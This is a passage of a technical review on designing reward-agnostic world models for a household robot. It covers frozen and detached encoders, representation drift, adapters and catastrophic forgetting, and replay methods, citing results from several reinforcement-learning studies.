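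Better targets can therefore recover details that stand out by some general standard, such as a ball that moves between frames, but they are less likely to recover details that matter only because of the reward. Similarly, Vakalis's model missed the hidden coefficient because it barely affected prediction. The robot's designers could add a target for cracks once they knew that cracks mattered, but the detached reward head could at most reveal the problem by repeatedly making the same serious mistake.

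### What the block leaves open

Even a perfect block makes a world model reward-agnostic only in the weak sense, because reward still affects its training data. Stooke and colleagues' maze experiment is a clear example. The agent rarely saw the goal, so they replayed a scene more often if reward followed it, with a probability proportional to

1 + Σₜ γᵗ|rₜ|

Reaching the goal earned 10 points, and replay was weighted by reward, so a scene at the goal was about eleven times as likely to appear in the encoder's training as one with no reward ahead. The detached encoder did slightly worse than a reward-trained encoder under uniform replay, but better under this weighting. Part of its success therefore came from reward's effect on which scenes it trained on, even though no reward gradient reached it.

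Hafner and colleagues guarded against this effect in Dreamer 4. In the Minecraft experiment, half of the training sequences showed a player completing one of the chosen tasks, and the other half were a uniform sample of the recordings. They trained the dynamics model only on the uniform half, to keep it from generating overly optimistic futures. A working robot could likewise train its actor on its successes and its world model on a uniform sample of its experience. But the robot's pursuit of reward would still determine what experience it had to sample from.

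### Heads that must follow a moving code

Blocking the gradient also means the encoder is no longer trained to keep the latent state compatible with the heads. Suppose one number in the latent state rises with the amount of grease on a glass, and the reward head has learned to predict less reward as it rises. A later encoder update could reverse the sign of that number. The decoder and dynamics model train together with the encoder, so they can adjust and predict just as well as before. But the reward head would then predict the most reward for the greasiest glass.

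If an update changes the latent state from z to Mz for some invertible matrix M, a linear reward head with weights w must change to wM⁻¹ to give the same predictions. Such a change in the latent state is a form of representation drift, a change over time in how the latent state encodes the same situation. The reward loss would rise as the encoding changed, but a stop-gradient prevents that loss from pushing the encoder back, so the head has to do all the adjusting.

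The reward head is the easiest to retrain. The robot can run stored images through the current encoder and fit the head to the rewards it recorded with them. Codes saved from the old encoder would be out of date. The critic takes longer because its targets include its own estimates, which are also wrong after the encoder's codes change. The actor can't improve reliably until the critic has recovered.

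When Keller and colleagues gave a pretrained agent a new task, they replaced the reward head, actor and critic with fresh ones and trained them for 5,000 updates while the world model stayed fixed. They then let the world model learn again, this time with reward gradients flowing into it. In Craftax, training the policy longer on the fixed model could improve the agent's initial play but made it worse at adapting afterwards.

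Policies seem able to tolerate slow changes in the encoder. Stooke and colleagues' policies learned well while the encoder changed, although in Atari it helped to update the encoder less often as training went on. They left open the question of how a changing detached encoder affects the policy. For a household robot, the problem would be worst just after it moved to a new home, when large prediction errors change the encoder quickly and the heads have had little time to adapt.

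## Frozen encoders and the problem of new situations

If the designers freeze the encoder when the reward-free stage ends, the heads no longer have to adapt to a changing code. The same view of the kitchen produces the same numbers on day one thousand as on day one. Freezing also closes the data route, which a stop-gradient leaves open, because a frozen encoder doesn't train on the data the robot collects at work. An encoder that was reward-agnostic in the strict sense when the robot left the laboratory therefore stays that way, however long the robot is rewarded for clean glasses.

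But the encoder also stops learning about everything else. A home contains many things that no laboratory kitchen had, and the robot has to handle them with an encoding its designers fixed in advance.

### What designers can freeze

| What they freeze | What this protects | What this forbids |
|---|---|---|
| The whole world model | Everything the model learned before deployment, from reward's gradients and from reward-driven data | Any lasting update, even to the predicted weight of a new pan |
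| The encoder only | The code, so the heads and any stored codes stay valid | Representing a distinction that the encoder discards |
| The encoder and the reward head, while the dynamics model keeps learning | The code and the link from code to reward, so the robot can adapt without receiving reward | New distinctions, corrections to the reward head and a change of job |

A fully frozen model might suit a factory line that never changes. In a home, it would mispredict how the same heavy pan moves for years, although the memory in its latent state might help for a few seconds after each lift. Freezing only the encoder lets the dynamics model learn the pan's weight, but the dynamics model is then reward-agnostic only in the weak sense.

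*stable-worldmodel* (2026), a paper on a platform for comparing world models, points out that freezing also prevents collapse, in which an encoder learns to give every image the same code.

### Two tumblers with one code

Suppose the laboratory kitchens contained only glass tumblers, and the encoder gives a clear acrylic tumbler the same code as a glass one, say (0.3, 0.8). As with the intact and cracked glasses, every later network must produce the same output for both. If E(x₁) = E(x₂) for two images x₁ and x₂, then g(E(x₁)) = g(E(x₂)) for any function g.

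The dynamics model now has to predict what happens when a tumbler falls on a hard floor, where glass shatters and acrylic bounces. If 80% of the family's tumblers are glass, the best single prediction is an 80% chance of shattering, with an average squared error of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. More falls, a larger dynamics model or longer training can't bring the error below 0.16, because the dynamics model never receives information about which material the tumbler is made of.

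The limit applies only to information missing from the robot's codes taken together. If the robot taps the tumbler and the encoder also handles sound, the latent state can store the clink. Real encoders also rarely give two objects exactly the same code. A later layer could amplify a tiny difference between the codes, but it would also amplify equally small differences caused by lighting.

The model's prediction error may not reflect what the encoder misses. If the encoder doesn't represent hairline cracks, a glass has the same code before and after the robot cracks it against the tap. A dynamics model that predicts "no change" then has zero error, because the error is measured in the frozen code. Comparing predicted images with real ones would at least show an error in a few pixels.

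### Frozen encoders that learned from images and video

One way to reduce the risk is to freeze an encoder trained on far more than a few laboratory kitchens. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used DINOv2, an image network trained by self-supervision on a very large collection of pictures. DINOv2 divides an image into patches and gives each patch its own list of numbers. The researchers froze it and trained only a dynamics model, on recorded movements without rewards. They set each task with a picture of the goal, and a planner searched for actions whose predicted outcome had a code closest to the goal's. The system therefore needed no reward head.

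They also tried frozen encoders that compress the whole image into one vector. All the encoders did about equally well in a simple maze. The table gives success rates on three harder tasks: passing through a door in a wall, moving a robot arm to a target, and pushing a T-shaped block into position.

| Frozen encoder | Code for each image | Wall | Arm | T-shaped block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 patches | One vector per patch | 96% | 92% | 90% |
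| DINO summary | One vector | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| R3M, trained for robotics | One vector | 34% | 40% | 42% |
| ResNet-18, trained to classify photographs | One vector | 12% | 6% | 20% |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to spatial detail that a single vector loses. The encoders were also trained differently, so the two DINO rows are the fairest comparison. The dynamics model trained on the summary vector couldn't restore the missing detail, just as it couldn't separate the tumblers.

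DreamerV3 learned its own encoder from the same reward-free data and matched DINO-WM in the maze and wall tasks, but it succeeded in only 30% of trials in the block-pushing task. A good general encoder can therefore beat one trained on the robot's own surroundings. New situations were still difficult. DINO-WM succeeded in 82% of trials when the researchers moved the wall and door, but in only 34% when the object to push could have an unfamiliar shape.

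Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to video in *V-JEPA 2*. They trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters to predict hidden parts of more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a dynamics model with about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot footage. The footage included failed attempts and had no task or reward labels.

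The researchers tested the resulting model on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, with ten attempts per task in each laboratory. Given pictures of the goal and of two intermediate steps, the robots picked up and placed a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%. In a separate grasping task, they grasped the box in only 25% of attempts.

The system was sensitive to camera position. The robot's base was often out of view, so the model had to infer from the image which way a command such as "move left" would take the arm. The researchers tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked throughout. They acknowledge that the information in the frozen encoder's output limits what the system can do.

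A frozen encoder keeps whatever emphasis its developers' choice of data gave it. Assran and colleagues filtered their largest source of video by selecting scenes that resembled those in a few reference collections, one of which shows people cooking, so their encoder may happen to suit a kitchen robot. A newer encoder is not always a safer choice. *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026) uses DINOv2 because an earlier comparison found it better than the newer DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2 for planning in two-dimensional navigation.

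### Reading reward from a frozen code

The household robot has to predict reward, unlike a planner that compares pictures. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2024) tested several well-known frozen encoders, including DINOv2, in two model-based agents, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, on ten simulated tasks. Agents that trained their own encoders from scratch usually learned at least as fast, and they did better on colours, sizes and objects held back from training.

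To find out why, the researchers compared the agents' world models on a pendulum swing-up task. The world models with frozen encoders predicted the next latent state about as accurately as those of agents trained from scratch, but they generally predicted reward less accurately. Agents with larger reward prediction errors tended to perform worse (a correlation of −0.66), while errors in predicting the dynamics had little relation to performance (−0.22).

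Unfamiliar images can't be the whole explanation, because frozen autoencoders that had learned from images of the tasks themselves also did worse than encoders trained from scratch. Reward gradients helped to shape the encoders trained from scratch, which gave them an advantage that designers of a reward-agnostic model want to give up. Reward also had some influence on the agents with frozen encoders, because freezing a visual encoder doesn't keep reward out of the layers above it. Schneider and colleagues placed a trainable layer between the frozen encoder and the rest of the world model, and the joint loss, which includes the reward loss, trained that layer.

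Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replied that the test conditions had been too mild. Those agents had trained on many colours and were then tested on a few more. Jones and colleagues instead changed something that had stayed constant during training. They trained DreamerV3 agents to drive a simulated car in clear weather, then tested them in fog, rain and darkness. The agent with its own encoder lost 79% of its performance in the milder conditions and 87% in the harsher ones. The agent with a frozen DINOv2 encoder lost 6% and 33%.

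The two results are compatible, since Jones and colleagues also found that encoders trained from scratch did better under mild changes. An encoder that learns with the task seems to fit the task's reward better, while a broadly trained frozen encoder handles surprises better. For a robot that will move between homes, handling surprises probably matters more. But Jones and colleagues trained each agent only three times per task, and reward still influenced every agent's world model.

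### How much carries over without any update

A robot in a new flat may not need to learn much, because doors still swing and water still runs downhill. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, call this reuse. They distinguish it from adaptation, when only part of the old knowledge applies, and from acquisition, when the new place follows unfamiliar rules. They tested reuse because it should be the easiest of the three.

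Their agents lived in a version of Four Rooms in which an agent can turn left, turn right or move forward one grid cell unless something blocks it. One agent, Dyna-Q, predicts its next observation directly. The other, TD-MPC, predicts a latent state that it learns partly from reward. Mesbah and Wu trained each agent in one room for 100,000 steps, froze all its weights and measured its one-step predictions in the other rooms. They scored each prediction by

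G = log₁₀(E / Ē)

where E is the error in the room being tested and Ē is the average error in the training room. A score of 1 thus means ten times the usual error.

The result depended on what the agents observed. Mesbah and Wu moved the training room 26 or 39 cells sideways and changed nothing else. Agents that observed their global coordinates made larger errors the further the room moved, although every action still had the same effect. Agents that observed their distance from the nearest obstacle in each direction were much more stable. Agents that observed both, the setup the researchers consider closest to real sensors, fell in between. The larger errors came partly from coordinates outside the range seen in training, and the distance measurements suited this particular test. A robot with a camera would not receive these distances directly, so its encoder would have to learn to infer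 them from images.

TD-MPC's encoder didn't reliably represent the agent's direction and local position the same way in every room. Probes that could read them from the latent state in the training room sometimes failed in other rooms. A robot's frozen reward head works much like a probe, so it could fail in the same way. If it learned to predict cleanliness from the latent state in one set of kitchens, its predictions could be wrong in new ones.

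The distance measurements carry over because two places with the same surroundings look identical to the agent. This also caused the problem with the tumblers. Merging two situations helps if the difference between them doesn't matter and otherwise does harm. A robot that knew only its distance from the walls could plan well in any bedroom, but it couldn't tell the toddler's room from an identical guest room. Designers who freeze an encoder have to guess which differences will never matter.

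### Learning new dynamics without new rewards

Orsula and colleagues froze the encoder, decoder and reward head of their simulated space robots and let the dynamics model keep learning. Before deployment, the robots had learned to predict reward while training with DreamerV3 for 20 million steps under varying gravity, friction, mass and random disturbances. The researchers then broke something on each robot and gave it 60 minutes of simulated time to recover.

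| Task | Failure | Actions per second | Steps in 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rover crosses rough ground | The front-right wheel locks | 25 | 90,000 |
| A spacecraft follows a moving target | Three of twelve thrusters stop working | 10 | 36,000 |
| A robot arm screws a bolt into a nut | The screwdriver's mounting bends by 15° | 50 | 180,000 |

During the 60 minutes, the researchers trained the dynamics model to match the codes that the frozen encoder produced from new sensor readings. They cut its learning rate to a tenth to limit forgetting, and added a little noise to the robot's actions to vary its experience. They also retrained the actor and critic on imagined futures, which the frozen reward head scored. None of this training used a new reward signal.

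The researchers compared this agent with three others and ran the adaptation three times per task. An agent that kept its old policy failed in all three tasks. An agent that adapted with access to the true reward performed nearly as well as one retrained from scratch on the broken robot. The reward-free agent recovered quickly at first but still performed worse than the agent with reward. Its performance then became unstable and declined, especially in the spacecraft and screwdriver tasks.

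Orsula and colleagues attribute the decline to representation drift. Drift can occur even with a frozen encoder because, in Dreamer, both the encoder and the reward head also take the memory h as input, and the network that updates h was still learning. The same sensor readings could therefore produce a different latent state after an hour, and the frozen reward head could not adjust.

The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't report measuring the drift. The actor and critic also trained heavily, with 2,048 policy updates for each real step, against a reward head whose mistakes nobody corrected, so they may just have learned to exploit those mistakes. The success of the agent with access to reward fits both explanations, since fresh rewards could help a reward head follow the drift or correct its errors. Encoding the same stored sensor readings before and after the 60 minutes would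 help to tell the two explanations apart.

The encoder's task was also fairly easy, because the robots received numerical readings of their own joints and the target instead of camera images, and the failures changed how things moved but not how they looked. Because reward had shaped the latent state in pretraining, the study tests whether a world model can keep updating without reward, but not whether a model from a reward-free first stage could do the same.

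Other designs keep the code fixed more strictly. *Sandwich-Residuals* (2026) describes SimDist, which also freezes the representation, the reward model and the value model so that the dynamics model has a stationary target while it learns from real experience. In DINO-WM, the visual code depends only on the current image, so changing the dynamics model cannot alter the code.

### Small additions to a frozen model

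To prevent the late decline, Orsula and colleagues suggest limiting updates to adapters, small trainable networks inserted into a frozen one. If h is the list of numbers at some point inside the frozen dynamics model, the adapter changes it to

h′ = h + A(h)

where A is the small network. A gives zero at first, so the adapted model starts out identical to the original. Removing the adapter later restores the original exactly.

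In *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models*, Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues (2026) tested adapters on a real robot arm that pushes a box to a goal. The unmodified model succeeded in 86.7% of attempts. When the researchers hid a weight in one side of the box, it never succeeded, and when they laid a cloth under half the track, it succeeded in 3.3% of attempts. They then trained the adapters on the errors in the model's predictions, using only 24 camera frames from three attempts. Success rose to 90% with the hidden weight and 100% with the cloth.

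The adapters had about 4.5% as many parameters as the frozen dynamics model. Retraining the dynamics model itself on the same few frames worked as well as the adapters for the cloth but reached only 20% for the hidden weight. The encoder stayed frozen throughout, and the training used no reward.

In simulation, the adapter that corrected for the weighted box reduced success with an ordinary box from 85.3% to 54%. A household robot could keep one adapter for each kind of pan, but it would need to recognise which pan it was holding. Suliga and colleagues leave storing and reusing several adapters to future work.

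Their results also make prediction error harder to use as a measure of success, because much of the error that training removed had little to do with the box's weight. An adapter trained on the ordinary box removed almost as much of the error in the side camera's predictions as one trained on the weighted box. But when tested with the weighted box, it succeeded in 6% of attempts, compared with 72% for the adapter trained on that box.

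Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, investigated which part of the error matters. They repeatedly reset a simulator to the same state, tried nine different actions and compared each prediction with what happened. They separated the error shared by all the actions, which they call the offset, from the part that varied with the action. In their main task, pushing objects, the offset made up 43% to 79% of the frozen model's error.

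An error shared by every action doesn't favour any of them, but it still moves the goal. Suppose the robot has to slide a tumbler to the 10 cm mark, and its model predicts a position 2 cm too far whichever push it considers. The robot will stop with the tumbler at 8 cm, because the model predicts 10 cm.

The offset changed from one attempt to the next. When Niu and colleagues reused a simple corrective shift from the previous attempt, the success rate was about 26 percentage points lower than when they estimated a new one. They therefore used two learners. A fast one adjusts the last layers of the dynamics model every few steps and resets when the attempt ends. A slow one trains small adapters on all past attempts and keeps what it learns. With an unfamiliar object, the frozen model succeeded in 24.7% of attempts, the fast learner alone in 48.7%, and the two learners together in 77.3% after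 100 earlier attempts.

Resetting the fast learner also helps keep the model reward-agnostic, because any bias the learner picks up from a narrow run of experience disappears when the attempt ends. The slow learner retains what it learns from actions the robot chose to reach its goals, so reward can still influence it through that data.

### Where the encoder itself has to change

Adapters behind the encoder can correct predictions about a heavy pan, but they can't separate the two tumblers. In *AdaJEPA*, Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit when they varied which parts of a model they updated after each action. Updating the dynamics model alone worked about as well as updating the encoder too when objects had new shapes. It was less effective for blurred or dark images and new maze layouts, because part of the mismatch entered through the encoder.

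Even a light update to the encoder left the model close to what it had learned in training. Wang and colleagues trained a decoder to turn the encoder's codes back into pictures. When the real block was red, a colour absent from training, the decoded picture could show a grey block. Planning improved only modestly in that case, probably because the model relied on colour to tell the movable block from the fixed marker. They conclude that such light updates may not be enough when a new environment requires features absent from training.

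Designers could add capacity instead of changing the old encoder. Mesbah and Wu mention methods that give a network extra parameters as new tasks arrive. To tell the tumblers apart, the extra parameters would have to receive the camera images directly. The robot's designers might train a small second encoder on prediction alone and append its 50 numbers to the existing latent state. The old reward head could keep using the old numbers, while the dynamics model used the new ones to predict which tumbler would shatter. But the second encoder would learn only from data the robot collected while working, so reward would influence that data from the start. The latent state would also grow with every addition.

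The other choice is to unfreeze part of the encoder. Jones and colleagues compared frozen encoders with ones in which they trained all the layers or only the last quarter, at a tenth of the usual learning rate. They then replaced the table in a robot-arm task with one of darker wood. Agents with fully trained encoders failed, and many appeared to look away from the table. The best agent, which had a partly trained DINOv2 encoder, lost only 28% of its performance. In tests of two encoders on two tasks, partial training gave the best result under the hardest conditions in three of the four combinations.

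This supports changing a few layers slowly, but those layers were trained before the table changed, so it doesn't test unfreezing in response to something new. Dreamer's joint loss, which includes reward, also trained the unfrozen layers, so designers who wanted a reward-agnostic encoder would have to add a stop-gradient. They would also need an encoder that could still learn, and long training can make that less likely.

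They would then have to decide when to unfreeze the encoder. Mesbah and Wu suggest that prediction errors could signal that old knowledge no longer applies. A robot might first train its dynamics model or an adapter, and unfreeze the encoder only if the error stayed high. But error can also persist because the outcome is random, as with the drawer that opens half the time.

A small new network trained directly on the camera images could help tell the difference. If it predicted whether the tumblers would shatter with a squared error well below 0.16, the frozen encoder must have been discarding something useful. If it did no better than 0.16, unfreezing the encoder would probably not help. This test works for tumblers because even the frozen encoder gives shattered and intact ones different codes. For the cracked glass, the robot's prediction error might never rise enough to prompt the test.

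The engineers would notice the cracks sooner if they watched for lost points. But if they unfroze the encoder whenever the robot lost points, reward would determine when the encoder learned and what it learned about. A trigger based on prediction error is more neutral but misses more problems. With either trigger, once the encoder resumes learning, the heads again have to adapt to a changing code, and training on the new home can erase what the encoder had learned about earlier ones.

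## What a continually updated world model forgets, and how to prevent it

Catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge through training on new data, makes the robot less competent, and it may also let reward influence the world model again. The robot's daily work keeps supplying data about glasses but none about the guest room. A model that initially covered many things could therefore end up covering mostly what earns points, even if no reward gradient ever reached it.

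### How a new lesson overwrites an old one

A network uses the same weights for many predictions. A training step changes those weights to reduce the error on the current data, and every other prediction that depends on them changes too.

Suppose the robot predicts how many centimetres a plate will slide when pushed. It uses the formula a + b·s, where s is 1 on a wet counter and 0 on a dry one. The plate slides 2 cm on a dry counter and 6 cm on a wet one. The robot has only worked on dry counters, so it has learned a = 2 and still has b = 0. On its first wet counter it predicts 2 cm, so the squared error is 16, and the gradient is 2 × (2 − 6) = −8 for each weight. With a learning rate of 0.25, one training step raises both weights by 2.

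| Stage | a | b | Prediction, dry | Prediction, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After learning on dry counters | 2 | 0 | 2 cm | 2 cm |
| After one step on a wet counter | 4 | 2 | 4 cm | 6 cm |
| After ten more rounds, each with one dry and one wet step | 2.11 | 3.89 | 2.11 cm | 6 cm |

The single step corrects the wet prediction but doubles the dry one. Setting a = 2 and b = 4 would fit both counters, but raising either weight reduces the error on the wet counter equally well, so the gradient splits the correction between them. Mixing old examples with new ones brings the dry error back into the loss, so the weights move towards values that fit both counters.

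For any network f, a small training step of size η on a new example changes an old prediction by approximately

Δf(x_old) ≈ −2η · (f(x_new) − y_new) · ∇f(x_old)·∇f(x_new)

The last factor is the dot product of two gradients, which measures how much the two predictions rely on the same weights. For the plate, the gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so their dot product is 1 and the dry prediction rises by 2 cm. If the dot product were zero, the robot would forget nothing, but it would also fail to generalise, because the same overlap allows training on wet plates to improve predictions about wet bowls.

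### Why deployment makes forgetting worse

Engineers in a laboratory can shuffle all their data so that every batch contains a bit of everything, but a working robot receives its data in order. Consecutive camera frames are nearly identical, and a week of work in a kitchen where the counter is always wet can push the weights in much the same direction thousands of times, with no examples of a dry counter to offset those updates.

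The robot also isn't told when one task ends and another begins. Some methods protect the weights that mattered for an earlier task, but they need a signal when that task ends. In *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2022) gave a Dreamer agent this signal and penalised it for moving its weights away from their values at the end of the previous task. It did worse than agents without the signal, and they suspect the penalty kept its weights from changing enough to learn the last two tasks.

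Storing everything would help prevent forgetting, but a robot has limited storage. Privacy rules may also forbid a healthcare or service robot from archiving what it records (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2025, *Knowledge Retention for Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*).

### Which part of the agent forgets

Researchers usually measure forgetting by how well an agent still performs an old task. A low score can mean that the world model has lost its knowledge or that the actor no longer uses it properly. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) examined the world model and actor separately in a small DreamerV3 agent, with 17 million weights in its world model and 1.8 million in its actor.

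The agent learned a series of puzzles in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. It had to unlock a door, get past a wall, step through a gap in lava, and travel between two rooms, in that order. Returns ranged from 0 to 1, and a run passed if the agent finished with a return of at least 0.6 on every puzzle. Most experiments had three runs.

When the agent learned two puzzles without replaying old experience, its return on the first fell from 0.96 to 0.0, 0.27 and 0.12 in the three runs. Nijjer then let the agent keep and replay everything it had experienced, but no run with four puzzles passed. Replay protected three of the four skills in every run, with returns staying between about 0.8 and 0.96, but the return on the wall puzzle fell to 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25.

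The world model seemed to retain what it had learned about the wall puzzle. Nijjer measured how much more reward the model predicted at moments of success than at moments without reward, then divided the final gap by the gap just after the agent had learned the puzzle. A ratio of 1 means the model's predictions still separate the two kinds of moment as well as before.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
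| Ratio for reward prediction on the wall puzzle, three runs | 0.99, 1.06, 1.01 |
| Reward gap on the agent's own late, often failed, episodes | 0.87, against 0.90 on selected episodes |
| Ability to recognise the end of an episode, where 1 is perfect | 0.95 to 1.0 |
| Critic's average estimate for states from old puzzles | Rose from 0.84 to 0.91 |

Nijjer had predicted that the reward head would forget selectively, but these results refuted the prediction. The critic's figure is harder to interpret because a critic should estimate the reward that the current actor will get. A high value on a puzzle that the actor now fails could therefore be an error rather than a sign that the critic has retained what it learned.

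A recovery test gives better evidence. Nijjer froze the final world model and retrained only the actor, entirely on imagined experience. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed in all three runs, and in one it also ruined the agent's performance on another puzzle. A second method had the actor generate many imagined attempts, scored them with the reward head and critic, and trained the actor to copy the best quarter. This restored the skill in all three runs, with returns of 0.85, 0.92 and 0.85 in the real game. None of the listed measurements tested the dynamics model directly, but the model must have predicted the old puzzle well enough for the actor to relearn the skill.

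### Why freezing one part didn't help

Nijjer also tried freezing parts of the agent during training on two puzzles without replay. When Nijjer froze the actor after the first puzzle and let the world model keep learning, the return on that puzzle fell to 0.0, 0.0 and 0.07. The actor still had the weights that had solved the puzzle, but the latent states it received had changed.

With the world model frozen instead, the agent never learned the second puzzle. Dreamer's actor trains only on imagined experience, and this world model could generate only the first puzzle. Nijjer stopped the experiment early, after a single run, so the result is only suggestive. The world model was also very narrow, and one trained on hundreds of kitchens during a robot's reward-free stage could generate a much wider range of experience.

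Replay didn't stop the latent state from drifting. In the four-puzzle chain, Nijjer tested whether a frozen set of action preferences would still favour the old actions when given the newly encoded states. For the puzzle with the weakest result, the margin in favour of those actions had fallen to −0.25, compared with 4.5 and 2.7 for more stable puzzles. Heads that kept training alongside the world model adapted to this drift, while frozen heads performed worse over time. That fits Orsula and colleagues' explanation for the late decline of their space robots.

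This is only partly reassuring for designers who put a stop-gradient in front of the reward head. The reward head in this experiment adapted to the drift, but its gradient also reached the encoder and may have kept the code easy for the head to decode.

The actor also trained alongside the world model, but it lost the skill. Nijjer blames the way reinforcement learning turns imagined reward into behaviour, but hasn't established the cause. An overoptimistic critic is one possibility, because it could keep leading the actor towards rewards it never receives.

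The proposed remedy is to rehearse old skills in imagination before they fade. After every 2,000 steps on a new puzzle, the actor imagines attempts at each old one and copies the best quarter. All three runs passed with this method, both on the four-puzzle chain and on a chain of eight. An actor that copied successful real episodes instead also passed the four-puzzle chain, but it retained the wall puzzle less well, with an average return of 0.68 compared with 0.82 with imagined rehearsal.

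The first rule for scoring imagined attempts kept counting value after an attempt had ended, and on the lava puzzle between 10% and 38% of the attempts it selected for copying walked into the lava. Nijjer fixed this by ranking attempts that reached a reward above those that were only expected to reach one.

Rehearsal trains only the actor, so it could restore lost behaviour without reward influencing the world model. But it sorts stored episodes by the puzzle the agent was learning when each was recorded. A household robot's learning isn't divided by task in this way, so it would need another way to decide which old skills to rehearse.

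The study used tiny grid worlds and only one order of puzzles for each length of chain. Results could differ considerably between runs with the same settings. Every measurement concerned reward, the end of an episode or the choice of action, so the world model could have forgotten the colour of the walls and still scored perfectly.

### Keeping a random sample of the past

An ordinary Dreamer agent discards its oldest experience when the replay buffer is full, so a long stay in one home eventually pushes every other home out. Kessler and colleagues changed what the agent discards. Their method, Continual-Dreamer, uses reservoir sampling, which works as follows for a buffer with room for n episodes:

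1. Store every episode until the buffer is full.
2. When episode number t arrives, store it with probability n/t.
3. To make room for it, delete one stored episode at random.

Every episode the agent has seen then has the same chance, n/t, of being in the buffer. Suppose an earlier episode is in the buffer with probability n/(t − 1) before the new one arrives. The new one enters with probability n/t and replaces each stored episode with probability 1/n, so it displaces the earlier episode with probability (n/t) × (1/n) = 1/t. The earlier episode is therefore still in the buffer with probability n/(t − 1) × (t − 1)/t = n/t. After 4,000 episodes, a buffer with room for 1,000 would hold about a quarter of each home's episodes, however long ago the robot lived there.

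The rule uses neither task labels nor reward. On four tasks from Minihack, a more difficult family of grid games, it reduced forgetting more reliably than the alternatives that Kessler and colleagues tried. One alternative, which replayed episodes more often if they had earned more reward, performed no better than choosing episodes at random. While the agent was learning the last task, it trained mostly on old successes and got too little practice on the new task. At least in this test, ignoring reward when choosing which episodes to replay would not have hurt performance.

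Kessler and colleagues also tested whether the world model needed to learn from reward. In the version that explores with Plan2Explore, they trained the world model to reconstruct only observations, not rewards or the ends of episodes. Over eight tasks, average performance rose from 0.28 to 0.39, while forgetting rose from 0.13 to 0.19. With five runs and a spread of around 0.1, neither change is convincing. But removing reward from the world model's training did no obvious harm, and they used an observation-only version for their main results with Plan2Explore. The policy still pursued task reward as well as novelty, so reward still influenced the data it collected.

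Random storage also preserves any imbalance in the robot's experience. In Minihack, an agent that fails a task can wander for up to 100 steps, while a skilled one goes straight to the goal. Because the buffer stores whole episodes, a mastered task adds only short ones, and each long episode from a new task can displace several of them. As a robot improved at washing glasses, it would record less of the wandering through which it had learned about the rest of the kitchen.

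### How ARROW divides the buffer

*ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues, 2026) gave DreamerV3 two buffers of about 262,000 observations each. One holds the most recent experience. The other holds a random sample of all experience so far, stored as 512 chunks of 512 steps. Each chunk gets a random number when it arrives, and the buffer keeps the chunks with the highest numbers. Because all chunks are the same length, a long episode takes up more of them than a short one, so the sample represents each task roughly in proportion to the time spent on it. Each training batch comes from one of the two buffers, chosen with equal probability.

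The researchers trained agents on six Atari games in sequence. They scaled the scores for each game so that 0 is random play and 1 is the level ARROW reaches when it trains on each game alone. Forgetting is the average fall in score between the end of training on a game and the end of the whole sequence. Forward transfer is positive if an agent learns a new game faster than it would from scratch. The table gives medians from five runs, with total buffer size held constant.

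| Share of the buffer that holds a sample of the whole past | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None (DreamerV3) | 2.263 | 0.612 |
| 25% | 0.341 | −0.087 |
| 50% | 0.115 | −0.190 |
| 75% | 0.019 | −0.470 |

Forgetting can exceed 1 because DreamerV3 sometimes played far above the reference level before losing the skill. The table shows that the more old experience an agent replays, the more slowly it learns the current game. This tradeoff was smaller with the games in reverse order, where ARROW's forgetting was 0.264 compared with DreamerV3's 0.893, and ARROW also had better forward transfer. The results for the three shares overlapped considerably across runs, so the exact split probably matters less than having a long-term buffer at all.

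Alyahya and colleagues infer from the higher scores that replay kept the world model accurate. They didn't measure its predictions, and Nijjer's results show that scores can collapse while at least some of a world model's predictions stay accurate. ARROW's world model also trains on reward, as is usual for Dreamer. The buffer would work just as well with a detached reward head, since it randomly selects which data to keep.

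A random sample can still lose whatever the robot rarely sees. If the robot spends 1% of its time in the bedroom, about 5 of the 512 long-term chunks will come from there. If it spends 0.1% of its time there, there is a 60% chance that none will (0.999⁵¹² ≈ 0.60). The number of chunks from an old home also shrinks as the robot works elsewhere. If a robot spent its first 30 days in one flat and then worked elsewhere until the end of its third year, about 14 chunks from that flat would remain. Alyahya and colleagues acknowledge that any finite buffer will eventually lose tasks that the agent never revisits.

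Kessler and colleagues deliberately produced this failure. They trained an agent for 400,000 steps on one task and then 2.4 million on another, with a buffer that held 400,000 steps. The agent forgot the first task under reservoir sampling, much as it did when the buffer discarded the oldest data first.

They also tried favouring episodes that look unlike those already in the buffer, using a fixed network to compare them. This suits a reward-agnostic model, because a rare view of the bedroom would be favoured whether or not it ever earned a point. In the same unbalanced test, however, the rule kept too few early episodes for the agent to retain the task. In the main experiments, it reduced forgetting but had inconsistent effects on performance.

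Replay has a different problem when the reward changes. Kessler and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal in a grid of four rooms, then moved the goal without changing anything else. In most runs, the agent could solve only one of the two versions by the end. Its stored observations still described the rooms correctly, but its stored rewards were now inconsistent with each other. A robot with a separate reward head could keep replaying the old observations to its world model while discarding the outdated rewards. An agent that trains everything on one joint loss can't separate observations from rewards as easily.

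### Rehearsing generated experience

If the robot may not keep recordings, it can train on experience that it generates itself. DRAGO, the method of Sun and colleagues, adds a generator, a network that learns to produce plausible pairs of states and actions. When a task ends, the agent discards its data but keeps a frozen copy of the generator and another of the dynamics model. During the next task, it trains like this:

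1. The old generator produces a state ŝ and an action â that resemble earlier experience.
2. The old dynamics model T_old predicts what would follow.
3. The current dynamics model T trains to match that prediction, and also trains on real data from the new task.
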